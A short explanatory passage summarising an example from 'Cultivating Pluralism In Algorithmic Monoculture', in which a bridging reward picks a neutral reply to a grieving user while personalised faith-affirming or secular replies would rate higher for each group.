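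A chatbot can give different users different replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a person who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose each group rates its preferred reply 1.0 and the other 0.2, while both rate a neutral reply 0.65. A bridging reward would choose the neutral reply for everyone, although a chatbot that knew what each user wanted could give both groups a reply they rate 1.0.
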